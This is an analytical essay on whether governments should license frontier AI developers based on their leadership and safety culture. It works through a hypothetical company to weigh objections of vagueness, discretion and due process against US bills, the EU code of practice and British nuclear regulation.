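# Licensing AI developers on leadership and safety culture: the objections from vagueness, discretion and due process

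## What a culture condition asks, and who would decide it

Licensing AI developers on leadership and safety culture would let a government agency refuse, condition or withdraw a company's permission to build advanced AI if it judged that the people running the company give safety too little weight. The proposal concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies would need a licence to train or release certain models. Safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as meeting a launch date or staying ahead of a rival. International advisers in the nuclear industry coined the phrase after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. A culture condition is a licence criterion based on the quality of a developer's leadership or safety culture.

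Nobody has settled what an AI licence would cover. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, among several ways to enforce safety standards. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described separate licences for different stages of the work. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in them and another to release it. Smith also allowed for a single licence that a company obtains before it starts and keeps only while it meets the conditions. A culture condition makes most sense in that last design, because an official deciding whether a company may carry on for several more years has much more reason to ask about its management than one approving a single finished model.

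Smith's list of licence requirements covers information security, testing during and after training, and monitoring after public release. An inspector can check most of these against a document or a log. Why would anyone want a regulator to also judge the people in charge?

### Why judge the company as well as its models

Testing a model gives little information about how the company will build its next one, or what it will do when testing falls behind schedule. Tests of the present model are also incomplete. Smith observed in 2024 that leading developers were still discovering safety problems and new abilities in their systems after training and releasing them, and Anderljung and colleagues had made the unpredictability of dangerous capabilities one of their main grounds for regulation.

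Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for focusing regulation on the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They first ask which developers a law should cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering questions, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should identify developers by a more stable criterion, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

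Their second argument, which matters more for culture, is that a rule about the properties of single models misses some of the worst risks. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it. It might hire carelessly and let a saboteur into its safety-critical systems, or quietly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such things. It might use a powerful model inside the company, where no release triggers a review. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is alone, such as a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

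Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, so US law regulates drugs largely product by product. A lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law regulates the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system needs constant watching and a fault in one system can spread to others the developer builds or monitors with it. They argue that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

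All of this is persuasive, but it stops short of a culture condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan decline to endorse any particular set of duties. The duties they consider range from disclosure to the site licences and continuous inspection used for nuclear plants, with requirements such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board in between. A regulator can enforce most of these without judging anyone's values, for example by checking whether the risk officer does report to the board.

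The case for a culture condition also assumes that procedures protect the public only if managers follow them when doing so means giving something up. A company can appoint a risk officer and then ignore her. If catastrophic accidents are too rare to learn from, the organisation's habits may be the best available evidence of whether managers will listen to her. This is plausible, but it requires an official to predict future conduct from present attitudes, which checking an organisation chart does not. A critic can therefore accept the whole argument for regulating companies and still reject a culture condition.

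### One refusal and three complaints

Suppose a US regulator licenses frontier developers and reviews each licence every two years. A developer called Larch applies for renewal. The regulator refuses, on the ground that "leadership does not consistently put safety before release dates". It cites the departure of two senior safety researchers within a year, management's decision to cut pre-release testing from eight weeks to five, and interviews in which several employees described pressure to ship. Larch's models have passed every test the regulator set, and none has caused a serious incident.

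Larch and its regulator are invented. The evidence is deliberately ambiguous, so sensible people could disagree about whether it is worrying or ordinary for a fast-growing company.

Larch has three complaints that critics of such powers often treat as one. One is that the condition is vague. A vague rule does not tell people what it requires or officials how to apply it. Larch cannot tell from the word "consistently" whether one shortened test period in two years is too many, or whether five weeks would have been fine if the schedule had never promised eight.

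Another objection is about discretion, an official's freedom to choose among several lawful decisions. The regulator could have renewed the licence for six months, or renewed it on condition that every test period last eight weeks, but it chose the harshest option open to it. If a rival with a similar record had its licence renewed the month before, Larch will want to know why the regulator treated the two companies differently.

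The remaining complaint is about due process, the US constitutional duty to give fair procedure before taking life, liberty or property. An existing licence can count as a protected liberty or property interest, which the government can't take away without fair procedure. Larch has not seen the interview notes and does not know who spoke. Nobody gave it the chance to explain that the test period shrank because new software runs the same tests faster.

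A rule can have any one of these defects without the other two:

- **Vagueness alone.** A statute makes a developer pay damages if it behaves "irresponsibly", and a jury decides after a full trial. No regulator picks the outcome and the procedure is ample, but the developer still cannot tell what to do on Monday.
- **Discretion alone.** Every developer must file its safety audit by 31 March, and after a full hearing the regulator may fine a late filer, suspend it or let it off, as the regulator thinks best. The duty could hardly be clearer.
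- **Too little procedure alone.** A developer that files after 31 March loses its licence automatically, with no notice and no chance to show that the audit arrived on time. The rule is exact and leaves officials no choice at all.

The complaints are easily confused because a vague criterion tends to produce the other defects. An official who must decide what "consistently" means has, in practice, a wide choice of results, and a hearing is less useful when the company cannot tell which facts would change the answer. The complaints should be kept separate because they have different remedies. A precise definition of "consistently" would not get Larch the interview notes. With the notes, Larch could dispute what its staff said, but it still would not know how many shortened test periods the regulator will tolerate.

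### American law in December 2026

No US statute licenses AI developers on their culture. At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. In September, the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

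The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further into a developer's management than any other pending bill with a published text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, describe the internal governance that ensures the plan is followed, and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation.

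Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private verifiers rather than AI developers. The verifiers would assess the developers, including their "governance policies and practices". The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes verifiers as having a view of the developer's full operations and records and reporting to the company and the Under Secretary every six months. Verifiers would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

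The bill leaves verifiers to decide much of what would make Larch's governance good enough for that. Each applicant for a verifier's licence would submit a plan containing its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging governance, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan "adequate". Regulations would limit the verifiers' freedom by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Still, this arrangement moves the hard judgement from an official to a contractor without making it any more definite.

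It also lowers the stakes of that judgement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier who thought Larch's leaders were careless could report it, but that opinion alone would not let the Secretary stop Larch's work.

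Senate negotiators have discussed a broader power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Reuters also reports, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A secretary could perhaps read "reasonable steps" broadly enough to include staffing and test schedules, which would cover part of what a culture condition covers. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so any account of the power's extent is guesswork.

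Neither measure was close to becoming law in early December. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the Senate negotiations were at a standstill in late September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, then said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. By November he hoped for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

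Obernolte had hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Instead, on November 19, Trahan released the outline, but not the full text, of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of these changes would license developers or make their culture a ground for stopping them.

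Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Trump keeps his veto, and AP found on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on a bill's core ideas. The rival drafts differ widely over who should decide. Anthropic's proposal would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). At the other extreme, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it.

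### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union has described safety culture in more detail. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most powerful models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the chapter gives examples of its signs. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about risk. The people who assess risk have the independence and incentives to do it honestly. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and managers act on the reports they receive.

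These indicators are much more definite than "leadership does not consistently put safety before release dates", because a company can run the survey and read the result. But they are still only examples, no score counts as a pass, and nobody can simply measure "sufficient independence".

The Commission enforces the underlying law, the EU's AI Act, through its AI Office, and has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other means. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it must point to a breach of the Act, and poor culture would only be evidence of one.

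In the American example, Larch needs a licence and may not operate until an official is satisfied with its leadership. In Europe it needs no such permission, so the AI Office would have to act first. The same interviews, departures and shortened tests might lead the office to request documents, but Larch could keep selling its models in the meantime.

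## The critics' case: a standard that cannot be known, checked or kept out of politics

Critics of AI licensing have mostly objected to licensing in general and to the informal vetting of new models that the White House began in 2026, and they rarely mention safety culture. Some of their objections become stronger when a licence depends on an official's opinion of a company's leaders, and others no longer apply.

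*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a US agency could run a licensing system. The agency would have to write criteria for granting and revoking licences, often in advance, while experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. It would have to set tests for general-purpose models whose uses nobody can list. Developers also update their models constantly, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

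A culture condition avoids much of the trouble with uses and updates, because the licence belongs to the company and remains valid when the model changes. However, it makes the criteria much harder to write in advance. Guha and colleagues mention that some professions check an applicant's character and fitness, but they do not discuss applying such checks to an AI developer's managers. Critics can base four arguments on the difficulty of writing these criteria, concerning notice, arbitrariness, court review and political abuse.

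### Learning the rule from the verdict

A company can obey a rule only if it can work out beforehand what the rule requires. Larch learned what "consistently" meant only when it lost its licence. If the condition works this way, the refusal punishes Larch for guessing badly and does little for safety, because a company cannot choose the safe course without knowing what it is.

Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author, has made the same complaint about the vetting of models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026, he objected that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials. He argued that they will refuse every request until they have a standard. The delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball has a stake in this, since Page reported in The Free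 Press that month that Ball was joining OpenAI. He does not oppose looking at the company as a whole, so his complaint counts against unknown requirements but leaves open what a known requirement might cover.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with him that the standard is missing. The government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI and then allowed their release, and Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that nobody outside knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Private settlements make this worse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that Anthropic negotiated its terms in private, which left the next company with no guidance.

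In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) calls for published thresholds for AI models, like those in export-control rules. Those rules have long stated which encryption key lengths and computing speeds trigger a review, so a company could tell whether it needed permission even though the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Similar thresholds might work for a model's hacking ability, but it is hard to see what threshold could be set for the quality of a management team.

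Still, the argument from notice is much weaker if the regulator warns first. Suppose it had written to Larch a year earlier, saying that five weeks looked too short and asking it to restore the eight weeks or show by June that its new software ran the same tests. Larch would have known exactly what to do. If the regulator had also published its decisions, Larch's rivals would have known too.

Published decisions would accumulate slowly, though. Five licensed developers reviewed every two years would produce 25 decisions in a decade, and most would be renewals with little explanation. A warning can also be as vague as the statute. If a letter told Larch to "strengthen leadership commitment", Larch still wouldn't know what to change. The argument establishes that a regulator should not refuse a licence without a specific warning, and a regulator can accept that without giving up the condition.

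### Two inspectors, one company

Two inspectors could visit Larch with the same file and reach different conclusions. One might decide that managers cut three weeks of testing under pressure and lost the people most likely to object. The other might think that faster software explains the shorter testing, and that the departures were ordinary turnover at a company whose staff get job offers every week. Critics claim that both readings are reasonable and that no further fact would show either inspector to be wrong, so Larch's licence would depend on which inspector visited.

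Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson come closest to this argument in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* (2023). They call the auditing of algorithms "inherently subjective". They argue that the numbers in an accounting ledger either add up or they don't, whereas an algorithm involves trade-offs between privacy and security or accuracy, and science cannot rank those values. They were criticizing software audits and did not mention managers, but their reasoning carries over easily, since judging a safety culture also means ranking one aim against others.

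Drug regulators have evidence for checking their decisions that an inspector of AI developers would lack. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually knows where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage. Side effects are also common enough to detect statistically. A reviewer who wrongly approves a drug therefore has a fair chance of finding out. An inspector who wrongly passes Larch may never find out, because catastrophes are rare. If the inspector wrongly fails Larch, the model is never built, so nobody can learn that it would have been harmless.

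This argument treats two kinds of disagreement as one. The inspectors may disagree about how much safety should count against speed, which Congress could settle in the statute, at least roughly, and probably should. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball borrows a distinction from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University between democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a country will tolerate, and the technical questions of carrying out the answer. Or the inspectors may agree completely about values but disagree about what Larch's managers will do the next time testing runs late. The critic's argument applies to this second kind of disagreement, because no statute can settle it.

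The mere possibility that trained assessors will disagree proves little. How much it matters depends on how often they do, which would have to be measured. Several of these critics would leave AI harms to the courts, where two juries can also disagree about whether a company was negligent.

### Nothing for a court to test

Suppose Larch sues. To decide whether the regulator's findings support the refusal, a judge has to know what findings would have failed to support it. She can't know that if the condition rests on an expert's impression. If she also defers to experts on matters she can't assess herself, almost any evidence in the regulator's file will be enough to uphold the refusal, and Larch will have very little to argue even though it has a right to go to court.

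The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from October 2026, makes a related complaint about the president's current powers over AI models. It argues that companies cannot challenge the executive's decisions in court, because the executive need not meet fixed criteria or publish its reasons. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A statute could also require the government to publish its reasons, whatever the criterion for a licence.

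The critics' own comparisons point towards such a statute. Ball notes that the FDA's governing law lists the grounds on which it may reject a drug. The agency must explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then to the courts. Londoño thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but he prefers it to the White House's improvised version because it comes with public reasoning and a chance to appeal. Chilson appears to agree. Thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Chilson has warned that informal and arbitrary decisions can be even worse than formal regulation, because they favour people with connections.

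Suppose Larch's regulator has all of those duties and publishes ten pages of reasons, every sentence of them true. A judge can check much of this, including whether the two researchers left over safety or for better pay, whether the regulator considered Larch's explanation about the software, and why it renewed the licence of a rival with a similar record. A developer can challenge a refusal that rests on a factual error or ignores an obvious explanation, however loosely Congress worded the condition.

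She will struggle with the last step, from the agreed facts to the words "does not consistently". That may be the step that matters for Larch, because nobody disputes that it cut its testing to five weeks. The argument therefore shows that review of a culture condition is weakest where the facts are clear and only their significance is in doubt, but it doesn't prove that such a condition is unreviewable.

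### Friends, critics and incumbents

The political argument is that officials sometimes act for reasons other than safety, and a sufficiently open-ended criterion lets them do so without leaving evidence. An official can refuse Larch a licence out of dislike or renew its rival's out of favouritism, and either decision will look like professional judgement.

Londoño expects any agency that can approve models to punish companies that are out of political favour. The Cato Institute also worries about free speech, because a president could declare a model dangerous when his real complaint is that it is "too woke". Other critics fear that regulators will end up serving the companies. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, says in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that this happened with broadcasting. The FCC was supposed to use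 broadcast licences to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Industry pressure eroded those expectations, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

In their Federalist Society essay, Thierer and Chilson argue that a regulator devoted to one industry is especially prone to this because it shares the established companies' interest in not being disrupted. Companies that help to design the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licences in health care. They also cite an account of how licensing in medicine, plumbing and cosmetology, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, shut out many Black Americans.

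A culture condition could plausibly make things worse for newcomers. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter's attack on the FRONTIER Act, proposes a useful test of whether a new lab can read its obligations, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. A lab cannot budget for an inspector's good opinion. A company of forty people also has no history of staff surveys to show and perhaps no risk officer, and an inspector used to large developers might mistake that for immaturity. But this worry is smaller if the law covers only the biggest spenders, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

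Precise rules do not prevent political retaliation. An official can enforce a filing deadline against an enemy and overlook it for a friend. Londoño's own example of political abuse is the FDA, which he accuses of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, under a detailed statute. The commerce secretary took Anthropic's models off the market in June without using a culture condition. A critic who objects to the culture condition because of retaliation therefore has to show that it adds to a danger that already exists.

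A culture condition probably makes it easier for an official to punish a disliked company. Under a deadline rule, the official must wait for the company to miss a deadline. Under a culture condition, the official can soon find grounds, since any large developer will have some departures, shortened schedules and unhappy employees. Selective enforcement is also harder to expose. If the regulator fines Larch for filing on 2 April and ignores a rival that filed on 3 April, anyone can see the difference in treatment. But two companies' cultures are never identical, so the regulator can always find some difference to justify treating them differently. For the same reason, an honest regulator can't prove its good faith. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that AI may need a licensing regime, but says it is hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about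 safety or from a wish to crush a disliked company.

The condition also applies to what people say. Suppose Larch's chief executive tells a conference that the regulator's tests are a waste of time. A fair-minded inspector might reasonably note the remark as evidence of how the leadership regards safety testing, but a vindictive official would want to punish it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the FDA, because its future products need approval and a good reputation can speed that up. A developer facing renewal every two years would have a similar reason to keep its executives quiet, even if no one threatened it.

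A government openly determined to hurt Larch can already use export controls or a supply-chain designation, so the culture condition makes a limited difference there. The condition is more dangerous when used by officials who would never deliberately misuse an export control, but who find Larch's managers irritating and let that influence a judgement they sincerely believe is about safety.

### What the critics would do instead

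The critics disagree about the alternative to licensing. Thierer and Chilson want no new agency and would rely on existing regulators, the common law and rules for particular uses of AI. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026), Carl Schonander and Mark MacCarthy, who were not writing against licensing, propose that Congress affirm that existing consumer protection law covers AI companies and add narrow rules on catastrophic risk. Their proposal would leave Larch's managers alone unless their products broke the law or fell under one of those rules.

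The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The companies promised "robust internal controls", a team with the power to apply them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The Federal Trade Commission might punish broken promises, and after an accident a court could use the audits to tell recklessness from bad luck. But the piece raises the question of which agency or document would decide whether the controls are "robust". That question is the closest any of these critics comes to the objection to a culture condition, and it concerns an arrangement the Cato Institute mostly likes.

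If the law relied on liability after harm, no one would have to judge Larch's attitudes until something went wrong. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the damage afterwards, and that no one could after a true catastrophe. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. This objection seems right for the disasters that motivate AI licensing, but it is much weaker against liability for ordinary harms. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that approval and liability exist side by side in many industries, so a legislature need not choose between them.

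Disclosure is milder than licensing. Larch would have to publish that it had cut its testing to five weeks, and customers, journalists and investors could judge that for themselves. Ball criticises officials and their allies who treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophic risks those laws addressed. Thierer and Chilson are less keen on disclosure, noting that food labels have little effect on what people buy. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, says that many of their concerns about licensing apply equally to disclosure, registration and audits. An agency short of experts will also struggle to verify a company's disclosures.

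Ball's main proposal is a law under which private bodies, supervised by the government, compete to verify developers. This is meant to keep politicians away from technical judgements, but Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, doubts that it would. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere when an agency would not give the top rating. A verifier judging Larch's leadership would have even more discretion, because there may be no equivalent of a loan default to show that its judgement was wrong.

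Narrow technical rules are the most direct answer to vagueness. Londoño asks Congress for clear parameters that cover only significant risks, and for limits on the regulators. Under a rule requiring eight weeks of testing before every release, Larch would have known exactly what was required. But the rule would also have outlawed Larch's five weeks of testing even if the new software really did run the same tests, and it would have approved a company that spent eight weeks running useless ones.

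Wheeler's alternative avoids that problem. He would drop the licences and have a new agency enforce technical and behavioural standards on everyone who offers AI, including the makers of small open-source models. His example is the FCC's regulation of Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC required the toy to meet its limits on such signals and left the design to the manufacturer. Despite the title of his essay, Wheeler is fairly close to the supporters of a culture condition. He wants a regulator to judge how AI companies behave, provided it states the result it expects and holds all of them to it.

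## The answer from goal-based regulation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, and its inspectors already judge how well a company's leaders put safety first, which is much of what critics of a culture condition call unworkable. ONR practises goal-based regulation, in which the law states the required outcome and the company must show how it achieves it. Defenders of this approach think the critics compare a vague standard with an ideal rule, when real rules multiply, conflict and lead people to follow the wording but miss the purpose. They argue that a stated goal can be more predictable than such rules if the regulator publishes guidance and keeps talking to the companies.

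### Why more rules can mean less certainty

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted a simple rule that drivers must stop and look before crossing a railway. Another judge, Benjamin Cardozo, replied with cases in which stopping to look would be unwise. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) retells the dispute and gives the conventional lesson that lawmakers should usually write a rule when they want people to know in advance what the law requires.

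John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, thinks this holds only for simple matters. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, sets out a theory of legal certainty in four steps:

1. Where the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, precise rules give more certainty than broad principles.
2. Where the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, principles give more certainty than rules.
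3. Binding principles backed by non-binding rules do better still.
4. Certainty is greatest when regulators and companies also discuss cases continually, and so come to share a sense of what the principles require.

To see how the second step works, suppose the regulator requires eight weeks of testing before every release. Developers change their models constantly, so the regulator soon has to exempt minor updates, and then to define "minor". Larch splits one large upgrade into three small ones, so the regulator adds a rule for counting updates together. Then a security flaw needs fixing overnight, so the regulator allows emergency releases, and an official has to decide what counts as an emergency. Although each rule was precise when the regulator wrote it, together they leave gaps for Larch's lawyers to find, and an official can choose which rule to apply when two conflict.

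A broad duty to test for long enough to find serious dangers would have caught the split upgrade at once, but Larch couldn't have learned from it whether five weeks was enough. The second step is therefore more convincing about companies looking for loopholes than about an honest company with a borderline case.

Braithwaite's third step is meant to help honest companies. The regulator could publish a guideline that eight weeks of testing will normally satisfy the duty, and accept less from a developer that shows its shorter tests are as good. Larch would then know what was normally enough and what it had to prove if it did something else. A company that spent eight weeks on useless tests would still breach the duty. Europe has a similar arrangement for AI, with a voluntary code backed by a binding Act.

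Frontier AI clearly belongs among the complex, changing and expensive activities Braithwaite describes. He supports the theory partly with evidence that nursing-home inspectors rated more consistently under a few broad standards than under hundreds of specific ones. But his principles mostly govern what people do, while a culture condition concerns the kind of organisation they run. His argument doesn't show that judgments about culture would be as predictable as judgments about conduct.

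Rules also do more than provide certainty. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks lawyers often overstate the argument from certainty, and treats rules mainly as a way of allocating power. On that view, Larch could find its regulator perfectly predictable and still object that an official, not Congress, had decided how much safety was enough.

### How ONR judges a company's leaders

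None of the 36 standard conditions in a British nuclear site licence explicitly requires good leadership, but three come close. Condition 17 requires management systems that give due priority to safety. Condition 10 requires adequate training for everyone whose work may affect safety, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes to include leadership training. Condition 36 requires enough money and competent staff to run the site safely.

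ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which rank below the conditions, guide inspectors and do not bind companies. In one of them, MS.1, ONR expects directors and managers to make safety a visible commitment and to resolve conflicts between safety and other priorities. The principles are supplemented by more detailed guides for inspectors, which rank below them. One of these guides, *Safety leadership*, reissued in February 2026, describes five kinds of behaviour, summarised here with questions an inspector might put to Larch.

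| Behaviour | What the inspector looks for | A question for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks about safety | Leaders explain their decisions, especially when safety competes with cost or schedule | What did managers tell staff when they cut testing to five weeks? |
| Acts safely | Decisions match the company's stated policy, and leaders report their own mistakes | When did Larch last delay a release because of a safety concern? |
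| Maintains standards | Leaders notice departures from the standard and correct them | Who checked that the shorter tests find the same faults? |
| Engages others | Leaders seek out sceptics and people reluctant to speak up | Did anyone ask the two researchers for their objections before they left? |
| Recognises good behaviour | Leaders reward people who report their own errors | What happened to the last engineer who reported a mistake? |

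Inspectors consider how often and how consistently leaders behave in these ways, and allow for each person's role and authority. They also look for evidence that someone else could check. For example, they look at whether the company considers safety behaviour when it promotes managers and reviews their performance, whether its planning process requires people to challenge assumptions, and whether it has a way of dealing with leaders who behave badly. ONR expects companies to assess their own leadership periodically and to commission independent assessments. These may use staff surveys or feedback from colleagues at every level, and should include the views of the people being led. ONR tells inspectors to form an overall judgement and not to use the five behaviours as a checklist or a scoring system.

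The guide sets no point at which weak leadership becomes a breach of the licence. ONR inspectors generally start with advice. If that fails, they can write formally to the company, then serve an improvement notice ordering it to fix a breach by a set date, and in serious cases prosecute. A notice or a prosecution requires a breach of the law, and ONR acknowledges that no statute explicitly requires good leadership. The inspector therefore has to tie a concern about leaders to something the law does require, such as a management system that gives safety due priority. Directors have a personal reason to take the advice seriously, because a court can convict them if their neglect led to a safety offence, and can then disqualify them from running companies.

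### Larch in front of a British inspector

Suppose Larch worked under conditions like these. The inspector learns in March that testing has fallen from eight weeks to five, and asks why. Larch says the new software runs the same tests faster. The inspector asks to see the test logs and the record of the decision. If the logs confirm this and someone responsible for safety approved the change, the inspector probably closes the matter with some advice about explaining such decisions to staff.

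Now suppose the logs are fine but no record of the decision exists, because a product manager shortened the schedule by email. The inspector then has a definite finding that Larch's management system let one person cut safety testing without a safety review, which is hard to reconcile with giving safety due priority. The inspector can state this in a formal letter and ask for a review procedure by June. If Larch does nothing, an improvement notice can require the procedure.

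British nuclear licensees keep a record, called the nuclear baseline, of the posts and skills they need to run the site safely, and they assess changes to the organisation against it. An inspector could treat the two researchers' departures as a similar question of staffing. She could ask which safety tasks they did, who does them now, and whether that person is qualified, without having to guess why they left. She could use the interviews about pressure to ship to decide where to look, but she would need other evidence to support them before they could justify a notice.

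By this stage the inspector no longer relies on the phrase "does not consistently put safety before release dates". The inspector used a broad idea of good leadership to decide what to investigate, then acted on a specific failure that Larch could understand, dispute or fix. A critic might ask why the law doesn't simply require the review procedure and leave culture out. One answer is that nobody would have thought to list that procedure until Larch's case showed the need for it. Another is that British conditions typically require companies to "make and implement" adequate arrangements, and a company that appoints a risk officer but ignores her has not implemented the arrangement it made.

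ONR makes a much broader judgement when it decides whether to grant a licence. According to its *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant must show that its board and senior team can maintain an effective safety culture. It may also have to go through "shadow working", a period in which it runs itself as though it already had the licence while ONR watches. If ONR finds shortcomings that would prevent a licence, it tells the applicant and gives it a chance to correct them. If it still refuses, it gives its reasons in writing. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review its process or ask a court to check that the decision was lawful.

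Larch got none of that warning, so the British procedure would have removed most of its complaint about notice. It would have done less about discretion, since ONR still decides what "adequate" and "due priority" mean. The comparison is also limited because a British site licence has no two-year expiry date and a power reactor may run for 60 years or more. Inspectors and managers therefore have decades to develop the shared understanding that Braithwaite's fourth step requires. Larch's regulator would meet a company that had changed its products, and probably many of its managers, since the last review.

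### What the approach needs from an AI regulator

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the fullest attempt to apply this thinking to AI. They recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. They would decide how specific to be for each requirement separately. A requirement should be specific when experts understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it, and when companies particularly need legal certainty. It should stay general when a specific rule would probably be wrong or soon out of date.

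These tests give different answers across nine safety practices. Rules about what developers must report to the government could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what information they want. Rules for testing dangerous capabilities should stay general, because the methods are immature and the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model. Culture is not one of the nine practices, but by the same tests its requirements would also be general, because nobody can yet specify which management habits prevent an AI catastrophe.

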